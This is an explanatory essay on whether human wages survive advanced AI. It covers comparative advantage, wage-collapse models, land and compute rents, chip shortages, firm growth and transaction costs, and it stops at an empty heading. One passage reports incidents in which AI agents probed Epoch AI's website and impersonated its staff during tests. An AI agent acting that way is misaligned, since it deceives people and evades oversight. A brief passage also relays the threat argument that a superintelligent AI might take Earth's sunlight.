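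His numerical example shows how much depends on one of these conditions holding. Physical and mental work matter equally to output, but replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much compute as replacing an hour of mental work. With compute growing by about 22 per cent a year, AI takes over mental work after 11.5 years, and labour's share of income settles at a half. After 92 years there is enough compute for AI to do physical work as well. Bara puts labour's share at zero by year 100, but Restrepo's formula gives about 17 per cent in that year and less than 1 per cent only after about 115 years. If compute doubled every year, the 92 years would shrink to 27. A very large difference in compute requirements delays the fall of labour's share towards zero, but only an infinite difference or a limit on compute prevents it.

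### How wages can collapse

Korinek and Suh make different assumptions and get a much sharper fall. Tasks in their model are complements, so doing more of one adds little unless the others also increase. People can do every task, while machines can do only those below a level of complexity that rises exponentially over time. In those tasks, one unit of capital does the work of one unit of labour.

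Labour earns more than capital as long as it is scarce relative to the tasks that only people can do. Each advance in automation removes some of those tasks, and the people who did them crowd into the rest. Labour stops earning more than capital when the ratio of automated to human-only tasks reaches the ratio of capital to labour. With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, this happens once machines can do ten elevenths of the tasks, even though the other eleventh still needs people. In Korinek and Suh's illustration of this case, which assumes strongly complementary tasks and a fixed stock of capital, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 83 per cent of tasks, and then fall by about 85 per cent.

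New investment, by contrast, raises wages by making labour scarcer relative to machines, so the outcome depends on whether capital grows fast enough to keep up with automation. If the supply of human-only tasks never runs out, the formulas and parameters in the paper imply that wages keep growing as long as automation removes less than 18 per cent of the remaining human-only tasks each year. Wages grow fastest when it removes 9 per cent. Above 18 per cent, they fall to the level of the return on capital and stay there.

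Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios.

| Scenario | What happens to wages |
|---|---|
| Machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year, without end | They grow with output, at roughly 2 per cent a year |
| Machines can do every task after 20 years | They grow slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Machines can do every task after 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
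| A rapid burst of automation leaves a long tail of human tasks | They collapse, then begin to recover around year 9 |

In the two scenarios where machines come to do everything, output grows by 18 per cent a year after the collapse. With the paper's starting values, the wage falls by nearly two thirds, from about 1.4 units of output to 0.5. Smith, who recommends the paper, takes wages staying above zero as a sign that comparative advantage still matters. This seems mistaken, because machines in the model are exactly as good as people at every task they can do. Once they can do everything, neither side has a comparative advantage in anything. The final wage of 0.5 is what people would earn in the same economy without machines.

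This corresponds to the case in the trade model where AI's lead is the same in every task, so trade adds nothing to what people could produce alone. If AI's lead varied between tasks, as it surely would, people would gain something from trade. But that gain is different from the income they lose in the collapse. Before the collapse, they earned almost three times the autarky wage because machines required human labour. Comparative advantage does not protect that extra pay and only ensures that people earn no less than they could without machines.

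Wages fare better in two extensions of the model. In one, automation also speeds up research, and wages rise again along with output even after machines have taken over. In the other, a government slows automation to keep wages growing. It doesn't need to intervene until about year 14 of the 20-year scenario, and from then on wages grow exponentially instead of collapsing. Slowing automation reduces output, slightly at first but eventually by nearly everything the economy could have produced.

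### When technology must raise wages

There is also a strong argument that workers could benefit from the ease of building more machines, even though it seems to threaten them. *Robot arithmetic* (Caselli and Manning, 2019) concludes that new technology is unlikely to lower wages for all workers, and that it will raise average wages if investment goods, such as machines and chips, get cheaper relative to consumer goods. Most data show that their relative price has been falling.

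Caselli and Manning (2017), in the discussion-paper version of *Robot Arithmetic*, give a short proof that workers receive the whole gain from better technology in a competitive economy with one good and one kind of worker. Workers receive whatever remains of output after firms have paid for materials and capital, and better technology raises output from the same inputs. Firms may respond by using more machines, but the last machine adds just enough to output to pay for itself, so this takes nothing away from workers. The gain goes to labour because the number of workers is fixed, whereas firms can get more machines and materials at a constant cost.

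With many goods and many kinds of worker, the condition about investment goods guarantees a higher average wage. Even without that condition, at least one kind of worker must gain. If people can move freely between occupations, so that pay differs only because some jobs require more training or are more unpleasant, everyone gains. Caselli and Manning think free movement is not a bad approximation to the long run, because employment in different occupations has changed enormously while relative pay has changed only modestly.

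Some workers can lose heavily even if the average rises. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) divides workers into three groups. Some, such as customer service staff and routine coders, do work that AI can replace. Others, such as machine learning engineers, are needed to build AI. A third group, which includes teachers and nurses, does neither kind of work. As AI becomes more productive, the builders' pay rises faster than output, and the third group's pay rises in line with output. Replaceable workers have to match the price of AI, so their pay falls in absolute terms, and the size of the fall does not depend on how many of them AI has already displaced. This is the compute-equivalent wage applied to an economy where AI can do only part of what people do. The fall is smaller if one company has a monopoly on AI, because the monopolist keeps the price up.

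The wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model is harder to reconcile with Caselli and Manning's theorem, since the model has only one kind of worker, one good and competitive markets. The results differ because Caselli and Manning assume a constant interest rate and compare economies that have settled into a steady state. In Korinek and Suh's model, with the parameters they use, the return on capital after depreciation rises from about 6 per cent a year to 40 per cent when machines can do everything. An economy that can use machines to make more machines without people keeps growing instead of settling down, and the return on capital stays high because even at that rate people do not save enough to lower it. If the return had stayed constant, automation would have kept raising wages until the last task was automated.

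Both results are correct under their own assumptions, which differ on whether labour is still the scarce input. As long as people do something that machines cannot, cheap machines make their work more valuable. Once compute can replace people in everything, the cost of compute sets the price of their work. Caselli and Manning's theorem better fits an economy that has not reached that point, provided that the interest rate does not rise much and firms do not gain more power over prices. They add that workers could also lose out if robots needed a rare earth that nobody could produce more of, because the gains from new technology could then go to its owners.

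## Inputs that people and AI both need

Nobody can produce more land, which makes it like the rare earth in Caselli and Manning's warning. Energy and raw materials are similar, at least until someone finds more. AI needs all three to run, and people need them to stay alive whether or not they have a job. Smith treated this shared need as the exception to his argument that people can keep well-paid work.

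### When work pays for food

Ricardo's example counts labour as the only input. It leaves out the food and land that workers need, and it keeps the number of workers fixed whatever happens to the price of cloth. England's guarantee of doing no worse with trade than without it depends on keeping its own land. A person who rents the plot that feeds her is in a weaker position, because if the landlord finds a tenant who pays more, she can no longer fall back on growing her own food. This can happen without anyone stealing from her.

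A job can therefore support a person only if the work is worth more than the rent on the land, energy and materials that keep her alive. Her work may be worth less than that even if she has a comparative advantage in it, as an invented example shows.

Suppose an acre can either grow one person's food for a year or hold the solar panels and servers that run one AI worker. The panels and servers cost $10,000 a year on top of the acre's rent, while food costs nothing beyond the rent. An AI worker does ten times as much engineering as a person and twice as much teaching, so people have a comparative advantage in teaching. No school will pay a human teacher more than half of what an AI worker costs.

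| Yearly rent of an acre | Yearly cost of an AI worker | Most a person can earn by teaching | Cost of her food | Left after food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | $10,300 | $5,150 | $300 | $4,850 |
| $5,000 | $15,000 | $7,500 | $5,000 | $2,500 |
| $10,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $0 |
| $30,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 | −$10,000 |

The rent rises because the demand for AI engineering grows and AI's owners bid against farmers for land. The teacher's comparative advantage is the same in every row. Her pay nearly quadruples from the first row to the last because the AI worker she competes with gets more expensive. But her food becomes a hundred times as expensive, because rent is its entire cost and only part of the cost of an AI worker. Once an acre rents for more than $10,000, she cannot earn enough to feed herself.

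At very high rents the cost of equipment hardly matters, and she can feed herself only if she teaches more per acre than the AI does. In this example she teaches half as much. If an AI worker needed three acres instead of one, she would teach one and a half times as much per acre as the AI, and her pay would always cover her food. So when a shared input becomes scarce enough, whether a person can earn a living depends on absolute advantage in using that input.

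The result also depends on who owns the land. If the teacher owned an acre, she could rent it out for what her food costs and keep all her pay. That would leave her $20,000 in the last row, compared with $5,150 in the first. The guarantee of doing no worse than in autarky holds for her because she still has the land she would need to live without trade.

Smith's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* gives two historical cases of rich buyers drawing away a resource that local people needed. Large farm businesses use most of the Colorado River's water, which has sometimes left households in the area short. In India in the late 1800s, cash crop farming is thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions.

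People who fear superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any person) often make the same argument about sunlight. They argue that such an AI would not leave Earth alone just because the solar system is so large. Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose very little by leaving a gap for Earth. But somebody with $170 billion does not give a stranger $77 just because it is an equally small share. People might offer to work in return for the sunlight, but that would succeed only if they could use it to produce more of what the AI wanted than the AI could, which is the same condition the teacher faces at very high rents.

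One objection is that the AI's own effort may also be scarce, so using Earth's sunlight would take effort away from something better. If effort limits the AI, comparative advantage applies again and trade could be worthwhile. But an AI that can easily copy itself is more likely to run short of sunlight than of effort. The argument also assumes that the AI wants as much energy as it can get and does not care about people. If it did care about them, they might well keep their sunlight, but because of the AI's goals rather than through trade.

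### What happened to working horses

Economists often compare workers facing AI with horses after the arrival of engines. Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, opens by asking when humans become horses. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, points out that horses and people have always had comparative advantages, yet the combustion engine greatly reduced the value of horses. He argues that people's terms of trade with AI could similarly get much worse.

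According to Olmstead and Rhode's history of the American farm tractor, *Reshaping the Landscape* (2001), the number of horses and mules on farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918. By 1960 there were fewer than 3 million, and farmers had more than 4.5 million tractors. A mature farm horse needed about three acres of cropland for its feed. Horses and mules ate the crops from 93 million acres in 1915 and from 5 million in 1960.

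Smith thinks horses lost a competition for urban land and for the time people spent looking after them, while their food got cheaper. Competition for urban land can explain little of the decline, because most horses lived on farms. Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, a report for the US Department of Agriculture, counts almost 26 million horses and mules on farms in 1920, whereas Olmstead and Rhode cite an estimate of about 2 million off farms. The evidence for competition over people's time is better. In 1944, farmers spent about 760 million fewer hours caring for draft animals than in a typical year between 1917 and 1921.

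Smith is right about food. Tractors freed land that had grown feed, and the extra crops pushed prices down, which made horses cheaper to keep. But horses also lost value, and by 1925 a mature horse cost less than half as much as in 1915, after adjusting for inflation. Horses declined because engines made their work less valuable, not because tractor owners outbid horse owners for land in the way that AI's owners outbid the teacher.

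Farmers still paid for grown horses, which suggests that most horses did work worth more than their keep. But that work was often not worth enough to justify raising a new horse. Olmstead and Rhode find that the number of colts per horse fell by 7 to 9 per cent after a lasting 10 per cent fall in the price of a horse relative to the cost of rearing one. In 1931 the Department of Agriculture warned that breeders were producing only half the colts needed to maintain the population. Slaughter became important later. According to Csorba, the number of animals killed for pet food and other animal food equalled 6 per cent of the population's decline in 1940 and an average of about 40 per cent from 1948 to 1958.

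Tabarrok replies that people are unlikely to share the horses' fate. One of his reasons is that engines were about 100 times better than horses at every task, which made them close to perfect substitutes, while AI's lead over people varies by task. The history of the tractor does not support this contrast. Early tractors could plough but could not work between rows of growing crops, and the first model that could do both appeared in 1924. In 1940 about four fifths of the farms that had a tractor also kept horses or mules. In the 1950s farmers still used the animals mainly for planting and cultivating, which need little pulling power. Horses therefore had a comparative advantage in some work, and farmers used them for it, but the price of horses still halved and their number collapsed.

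Tabarrok makes a stronger argument when he writes that horses can't drive tractors. Farmers can use new machines to produce more, which has kept their incomes up while food prices have fallen. People also own the AI systems and can spend the profits on one another's services, whereas they spent the money they saved by using engines mostly on things horses could not provide. Horses never owned land or chose to trade, so Ricardo's guarantee did not apply to them. People can also vote for laws that protect them.

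Tabarrok names two developments that would undermine his case. AI's intelligence might stall while robots improved, producing fairly expensive machines that replaced workers without adding much to growth. Or AI might produce a new good that people could not make and that absorbed most of everyone's income, such as status symbols in a virtual world. Both concern the demand for human work. He says much less about the price of the land and energy that workers need. For example, a person who can use a tractor may still be unable to afford a field.

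The United States had 5.3 million horses and other equines in January 1999, and their owners kept nearly all of them for recreation. People may similarly keep paying other people for entertainment, sport and companionship because they want a human to provide them. *On comparative advantage and AGI* accepts this but notes that there are far fewer horses than before the car, and that no economic law guarantees enough of these jobs.

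### Wages when land is fixed

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, examines what happens to wages when AI can replace people in every task and some inputs are fixed. He uses a standard formula for a country's output:

output = A × L^a × K^b × W^c.

Here A is the level of technology, L is labour, K is physical capital such as factories and roads, and W is land. The exponents a, b and c are positive and add up to 1. AI workers count as labour, so adding them is like adding people.

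If labour and capital grow while land and technology stay the same, output grows more slowly than the workforce and the wage falls. For example, if c is 0.1 and labour and capital grow a hundredfold, output grows 63-fold and the wage falls by 37 per cent. Technology would have to improve by only 58 per cent to reverse that fall, which helps explain why Barnett thinks wages could keep rising for many years after AGI arrives.

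The outlook for food is worse. The formula implies that the wage divided by the rent of an acre is (a/c) × (W/L). Technology does not appear in this ratio because it raises wages and rents in the same proportion. If labour grows a hundredfold, an hour's pay therefore rents a hundredth as much land as before. A worker can still eat if new methods grow far more food per acre, but progress in making other goods does not help her rent land. The exact result depends on Barnett's choice of formula, which keeps the landowners' share of income constant.

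Barnett also argues that technology cannot improve forever. Even growth of 1 per cent a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He expects that once progress slows enough, the scarcity of land and energy will push wages down, as it did before the Industrial Revolution.

In those earlier economies, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because people starved and the shortage of workers raised wages again. AI could replace people who died or stopped working, which would prevent that shortage and let wages fall to the cost of running an AI. Barnett expects AI to eventually do more work than a person for the same energy, partly because people get tired and have limited memory and concentration. If he is right, people will be like the teacher who produces less per acre than the AI.

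He puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100 years. He did not derive these guesses from a model, and they also allow for laws protecting workers and for customers who prefer people. The two figures depend partly on different shortages. In the near term, AI workers might multiply faster than the factories and roads they need, while land and energy matter more in the long run. Tabarrok responds to the near-term worry by noting that a shortage of capital makes investment more profitable, so capital should catch up and wages recover, though he concedes that this could take a long time.

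Korinek expects the same shift in relative prices. Computers, robots and human labour may get cheaper while housing, energy and food get more expensive. But he points out that high land prices have always encouraged people to use less land, for example by building skyscrapers, and that nuclear fusion could make energy more plentiful. Machines may also eventually settle beyond Earth. These possibilities could postpone the shortage for a very long time without removing it.

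### Expensive chips and legal limits

Smith replies that AI may never use up the land and energy, because chips are so hard to make. Bottlenecks in chipmaking differ from a shortage of energy because people use energy, but not chip factories, to feed themselves and heat their homes. In the example of the teacher, if the equipment for an AI worker cost $100,000 a year instead of $10,000, she could buy her food at any rent below $100,000 an acre. This protection weakens as equipment gets cheaper, and Korinek is certain that the computing power of a current top chip will cost much less within a few years.

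Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* argues that chips are approaching a physical limit. It compares the 48-nanometre spacing of transistor gates on today's chips with the 0.34-nanometre width of a carbon atom and concludes that density can improve only about 140-fold. But 140 is a ratio of lengths, so if transistors shrank by that much in both directions, about 20,000 times as many would fit in the same area. A limit on density also would not stop anyone from building more chips. The essay adds that compute will always need land and electricity, but this counts against its conclusion, since people need them too.

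Legal limits could work even if chips became very cheap. Suppose a law reserved enough farmland to feed everyone. The teacher's food would still cost $300, even if AI's owners paid $30,000 for an acre elsewhere. She could earn up to $20,000, which would leave her up to $19,700 after buying food. The law would make land a producer-specific constraint on AI, but society would give up whatever AI could have produced on the reserved land.

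The restriction Smith favours need not be the hard cap on data centres that the American senator Bernie Sanders wants. Smith had earlier suggested taxing AI's owners as another option. He thinks most governments would act before people starved, because societies seem not to let a few owners take everything while everyone else dies. That is reasonable to expect where people's votes count, but it is a political judgement, and the Indian famine he cites shows that governments do not always prevent such outcomes.

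### Who receives the rent

High rents are also income for whoever owns the land. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, models an economy where AI makes some goods very cheap while the supply of another, such as land, is fixed. People own a basic resource that they can consume directly or use to make the automated goods. Total rent on the fixed good is then

rent = (β/γ) × (M − spending on automated goods),

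where M is the total amount of the basic resource, and β and γ measure how much people value the fixed good and the basic resource. Whatever people do not spend on automated goods, they divide between the other two in constant proportions.

Cheaper automated goods therefore raise rents only if people spend less on them in total. If the price of an automated good halves and people buy less than twice as much of it, they have more left to bid for land, and rents rise. If they buy more than twice as much, rents fall. Song thus rejects the claim that AI must make land more expensive. But this result concerns only how people divide their own spending. AI does not use land in the model, so the result leaves out the competition that hurts the teacher.

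In the model, access to the fixed good also depends on land ownership. If β and γ are equal, each person's share of the fixed good is the average of her share of land and her share of other purchasing power. Someone with no land and average other purchasing power therefore gets half the average amount, and someone with an average landholding and almost no other income gets about the same. Dividing land equally usually makes access more equal, but can make it less equal if the people who own the most land have the least other income.

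Song finds that owning compute is a less reliable source of income. In one simulation, where a fixed stock of compute is used together with other inputs, its rent falls almost to zero as technology improves. In another, where compute puts a hard limit on AI's output, its rent rises by about a third. Compute would therefore stay valuable only if Smith's bottlenecks kept limiting AI's output. Song wrote the preprint with extensive help from generative AI and states that its proofs still need a final check by hand. The rent formula is simple to verify.

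In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make wages collapse, possibly below subsistence, but still leave most people much better off because they have other sources of income, such as investments. In his earlier analysis, Barnett also mentioned government welfare and charity, and warned that people could lose their wealth through expropriation or revolution. Korinek proposes giving workers a small part of the fast-growing output, which could leave everybody better off than before, although he expects political obstacles. People who own nothing when wages collapse would depend on such transfers, since they would have no land to rent out and their work would not pay enough to buy food.

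## How fast an AI firm can expand

Expensive chips can postpone AI's effects on wages and land, but only while firms have trouble adding more of them. In most of the models described so far, capacity grows whenever growth is profitable. Real firms expand more slowly, and economists have two related explanations.

In *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959), Edith Penrose argued that a firm's existing managers limit how fast it can grow. A firm can hire managers, but not ones who already know its business and are used to working with one another. Newcomers learn this on the job from existing managers, who meanwhile have less time to plan new projects. Once the newcomers have settled in, the firm has spare management capacity and can expand again. The limit therefore applies to how fast a firm grows, not how large it can become. Suppose each manager can train one newcomer every four years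 without neglecting other work. Management can then grow by at most a quarter each year, and the firm needs about ten years to grow tenfold, however much money it has.

The second explanation is adjustment costs, the extra expense of changing capacity quickly. Economists often write them as

adjustment cost = (k/2) × I²/K,

where I is the capacity a firm adds in a year, K is the capacity it already has, and k measures how disruptive expansion is. Because I is squared, adding 100 machines in one year costs four times as much in disruption as adding 50. Spreading the 100 machines over two years roughly halves the total, and the firm has to weigh that saving against the profit it loses by waiting. Some adjustment costs arise inside the firm, such as training and reorganisation. Others arise in its markets, when many firms order the same input at once and push up the price.

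### What copying changes

Copying a trained AI system would remove much of the limit on growth that Penrose described. *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel developed with Besiroglu and Erdil, describes a hypothetical Google with a million AI engineers, each with the skill and unwritten know-how of its best people. Google would not have to find or train them one by one, as it does with people. If teaching an AI a speciality cost $2 million, for example, the cost spread over 10,000 copies would be $200 each. Patel therefore expects firms to give AI systems far deeper expertise than they could afford to give a human employee.

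In Penrose's account, newcomers also had to get used to their colleagues. Patel responds that an AI firm could copy a whole team that already works well together. Patel also suggests that Google could replace its 30,000 middle managers with copies of its chief executive, whose attention would then be limited by the number of chips available to run the copies. A central model would collect what each copy learned and share it with the others.

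Patel is only "25% sure" that this roughly describes how such firms will work, and he assumes a future where AI can do basically anything a person can. Current systems can't. In November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, six models, including the two that ranked highest on its index of AI capabilities, attempted real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met its standard for an employee, and copying such a model would give a firm more workers with the same shortcomings.

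A copy of an AI, however capable, starts with only what the original knew. When a firm enters a new industry, at least one AI has to learn the business, partly from customers and from experiments that can't be sped up. Patel accepts something close to this, as he expects a firm's private knowledge and data to become its main protection against rivals. General Motors, for example, could copy engineers as good as Tesla's and still lack Tesla's driving data.

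Patel also thinks copies would have no conflicting aims, so nobody would need to check whether managers were working for the company or for themselves. He does expect a worse version of this problem between AI executives and shareholders, who would know almost nothing of what the executives knew. But he assumes that the copies share the firm's aims. Epoch reported three incidents from October 2026 in which AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) probed its website and impersonated its staff during another organisation's tests. A firm with a million agents would need a way to notice such behaviour, and if people did the checking, Penrose's limit would apply to them.

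Customers are another limit. A reader of Patel's essay objected that when Google replaces an engineer, other firms lose a buyer. Google's owners would have the money instead, but they might not spend it on the same things. Copying AI workers also doesn't produce the chips, power stations and buildings the firm needs. Patel himself says compute would limit such a firm.

### Labour and manufactured good at once

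Two ordinary economic principles lead to opposite predictions about whether compute will stay expensive. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, sets them out in *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* (2025). The first is that when the population grows, wages may dip for a while, but people find new things to do and their labour keeps its value. The second is that when demand for a manufactured product grows, its price may jump for a while, but manufacturers build more factories and learn to produce it more cheaply, so it ends up costing the same or less.

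AGI would be both labour and a manufactured good. Under the principle that applies to labour, the chips, electricity and robots that make it up should stay expensive, because AI workers would keep finding valuable things to do. They should become cheap under the principle for manufactured goods, and people competing with AGI might then not earn enough to eat. Byrnes guesses that AGI would need well under $0.10 of computing and electricity an hour.

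He argues that the price at any moment depends on which side is moving faster: AI workers finding new uses for compute, or factories supplying it. If we assume that buyers and sellers respond to price with constant elasticities, then over a year

new price / old price = (D/S)^(1/(e + f)).

D is the factor by which the amount buyers want at a given price has grown, and S is the corresponding factor for the amount sellers offer. The elasticities e and f measure how strongly buyers and sellers respond to price. If D is 3 and S is 2.5, the price rises by 20 per cent when e + f is 1, but by only 5 per cent when e + f is 4. If D is 2.5 and S is 3, the price falls.

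Byrnes thinks that both principles, held firmly, imply that the world economy would grow by far more than 100 per cent a year. Whenever compute is expensive, building more is very profitable, and whenever it is cheap, finding new uses for it is very profitable, so supply and demand would keep increasing each other. He calls the problem a trilemma because standard economics treats such growth as absurd, and anyone who accepts both principles has to give up the assumption that growth will stay near its historical rate.

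One commenter said the two principles may concern different prices. A chip's price can fall to a tiny share of the economy's total value and still match the value of the work the chip does. Another said the race may go differently in each industry, so that people keep good pay in some and lose it in others. The historical evidence for the labour principle comes mostly from populations that grew by a few per cent a year, and the principle may not hold for a workforce that doubles every year. Land and energy limit the manufacturing principle, although Byrnes imagines the race continuing until solar cells and factories cover the Earth.

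### How fast capacity has grown

AI capacity already grows far faster than any human workforce. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it grew about sixfold. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations. The total stock tripled in 2025, and by January 2026 it exceeded the equivalent of 15 million H100s, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The H100 is an AI chip that Nvidia began selling in 2022.

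Single firms have grown even faster. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. Its rival Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A firm under Penrose's limit could not train managers at that pace. But both developers get much of their compute from other companies, which do the building and much of the hiring, so their growth is weak evidence that copying has removed the limit. One firm also cannot outgrow the industry forever. If a developer used a tenth of the world's compute and quadrupled its use each year while the total tripled, it would be using all of it after eight years.

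Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. The record for electrical power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. Computing capacity has grown faster because newer chips do more computing with the same power.

AI firms' expansion is getting harder to finance. According to *The AI Supply Crunch Is Here* (2026), Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle will together spend more than $750 billion on capital investment in 2026. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that these five firms' capital spending would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings. In its case study of Anthropic, Epoch nevertheless concluded that finance was unlikely to be the first thing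 to stop compute growth.

Computing capacity can't keep growing at its present pace for long unless each unit of it gets much cheaper. Investment in computing infrastructure was 1.4 per cent of US output in the first quarter of 2026, double its earlier share. If that share grew 2.5-fold a year, in line with capacity, it would pass a fifth of US output within three years.

### Where the shortages are

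Chip factories respond to demand much more slowly than data centres. Fortune (2026) reports that a new one can cost tens of billions of dollars and take several years to build, and that manufacturers expand cautiously because they would bear the loss if demand collapsed. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) adds that almost all AI chips come from a single company in Taiwan.

In 2025 the main bottlenecks were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, rather than the processors themselves, according to Epoch AI. High-bandwidth memory feeds data to the processor, and advanced packaging joins the two into one unit. Ordinary memory then ran short as well. In *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that contract prices for two common types were heading for four and five times their level a year earlier.

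Adjustment costs then arose in the market. Server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of the memory, and some operators delayed or cancelled new data centres because servers had become so expensive. SemiAnalysis also describes how fear of a shortage makes it worse. Operators who expect prices to rise buy early, and AI developers renew contracts for old chips that would otherwise return to the market.

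There is less evidence on electricity. AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts in January 2026, about twice what New York City uses, and SemiAnalysis lists gas turbines among the products whose prices have jumped. This suggests that data centres are competing for generators, but it doesn't show that electricity limited growth more than memory did.

### Scarce over months, more elastic over years

The rental price of compute is the best single test of whether supply has kept up with demand. Supply seemed to have kept up in late 2025, when *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley 2025) reported that H100 rents had fallen by 64 per cent from a late-2024 peak of $8 an hour. That probably overstates the fall, because an index cited in the same article stood at $3.06 in September 2024. Rents then began to rise. SemiAnalysis tracks one-year contracts, *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* (Asianet Newsable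 2026) reports rents collected by the data firm Ornn, and *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı 2026) tracks providers' public list prices.

| Chips | Source | Period | Change in hourly rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, rental index | Crosley | Sept 2024 to June 2025 | −23% |
| H100, one-year contracts | SemiAnalysis | Oct 2025 to March 2026 | +38% |
| H100 | Asianet Newsable | Jan to Oct 2026 | +35% |
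| H200, a later version of the H100 | Asianet Newsable | Jan to Oct 2026 | +160% |
| Newest group, listed prices | Sarı | Oct 2024 to Nov 2026 | +157% |
| Mainstream group, mostly from 2020–23, listed prices | Sarı | Oct 2024 to Nov 2026 | +19% |
| Oldest group, listed prices | Sarı | Oct 2024 to Nov 2026 | −40% |

These measures are rough. In mid-October 2026, an index of actual H100 deals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The mix of chips on offer in Sarı's groups changes over time, so the rise in the newest group does not measure the rise in any one chip's price. The measures also differ on when the shortage began. Rents on one-year contracts were already rising in the first quarter of 2026, but Ornn's H100 and B200 rents fell about 23 per cent below their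 January level before recovering in the spring, according to the Russian report *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026).

From late 2024 until about the autumn of 2025, rents fell while sales of new capacity grew quickly, as one would expect if supply was elastic. For most of the next year, capacity kept growing but rents rose, so demand must have been growing faster. Nvidia told investors in November 2026 that the large cloud companies were using all the computing capacity it had supplied. It added that some customers were renewing multi-year rentals of H100-generation chips at up to twice the original price, as IT之家 reported in *英伟达披露 GPU 租赁价格上涨* (2026). Nvidia has an interest in describing strong demand, but the rental data also suggest that demand was strong.

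The supply of computing power seems to be nearly fixed for some months at a time but to respond strongly within about two years, though at a rising cost. Over the two years as a whole, quarterly sales of computing power grew about sixfold, which could not have happened if supply had been fixed. The listed price of mainstream chips rose by 19 per cent, whereas if the cost of compute had stayed constant, rents on ageing chips should have fallen as newer ones arrived. Two years is too short to show what will happen to rents once new chip factories open.

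### Cheaper work from expensive chips

The price of AI work can fall even while chips get more expensive. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Econlib cites a 280-fold fall between 2022 and 2024 for a system as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT.

Those falls date mostly from before the recent shortage, but a similar fall seems to have happened during it. Nvidia said in the same call that the price of tokens had fallen by nearly 60 per cent since May 2026, and that rents for its B300 chip had risen by more than 60 per cent since launch. If both changes had happened over the same months, a B300 would have had to produce about four times as many tokens an hour for the income from them to keep up with its rent. Better hardware and software make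 such increases possible. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Cheaper tokens do not always make a task cheaper. Fortune reports that the research firm Gartner warned that even a 90 per cent fall in the cost of running models would not make AI cheaper for businesses, because agents use far more tokens per task and AI providers are unlikely to pass on the full saving. The largest falls in cost also apply to levels of performance that were once the best available but no longer are. A chip shortage therefore gives most protection to people whose work AI can do only with the newest models and a lot of computing. For work that older models already do well, the compute-equivalent wage can keep falling even while chip rents rise.

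## When dealing with people costs more than it saves

A person may offer to work for less than the compute-equivalent wage and still not get the job, because whoever hires her also has to find her, explain the work, agree on terms, check the result and enforce the deal. Economists call these expenses transaction costs. The argument that AI will keep trading with people holds only if these costs are smaller than the gain from the trade.

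### Supervision that takes longer than the work

The British economist Ronald Coase used such costs to explain why companies exist. In economic theory, prices draw workers and materials to wherever they are worth most, but Coase's *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) pointed out that this does not happen inside a firm. The Economist's *Coase's theory of the firm* (2017) explains that an employee moves to another division because somebody orders him to, and that firms are a response to the high cost of using markets. That cost includes finding out the relevant prices and negotiating contracts, according to a summary of *The Nature of the Firm*. An employer who hires someone once and then tells her what to do does not have to negotiate each task. The same comparison of costs bears on whether AI companies sell their models or keep them for themselves.

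Passing work to a colleague also takes effort. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a professor who wipes her own blackboard. A cleaner would do it for much lower pay, but the professor would have to find someone and explain what she wanted while the class waited, which would take more time than the few minutes it saved her.

An AI that supervised people could face the same problem. Suppose an AI worker rents for $120 an hour, or $2 a minute, and takes ten minutes to do a task that takes a person an hour. Giving the task to the person saves $20 of compute, minus the compute the AI uses to explain the task and check the result.

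| AI time spent explaining and checking | Most the person can earn for the task | The same if AI time costs ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| None | $20 | $200 |
| 5 minutes | $10 | $100 |
| 9 minutes | $2 | $20 |
| 10 minutes | $0 | $0 |
| 12 minutes | −$4 | −$40 |

The person may have a comparative advantage in the task in every row, and low pay can make up for slow work. In the last row, though, the AI's owner would lose money even if the person worked for nothing, because supervising her takes longer than having the AI do the task.

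### Newman's objections

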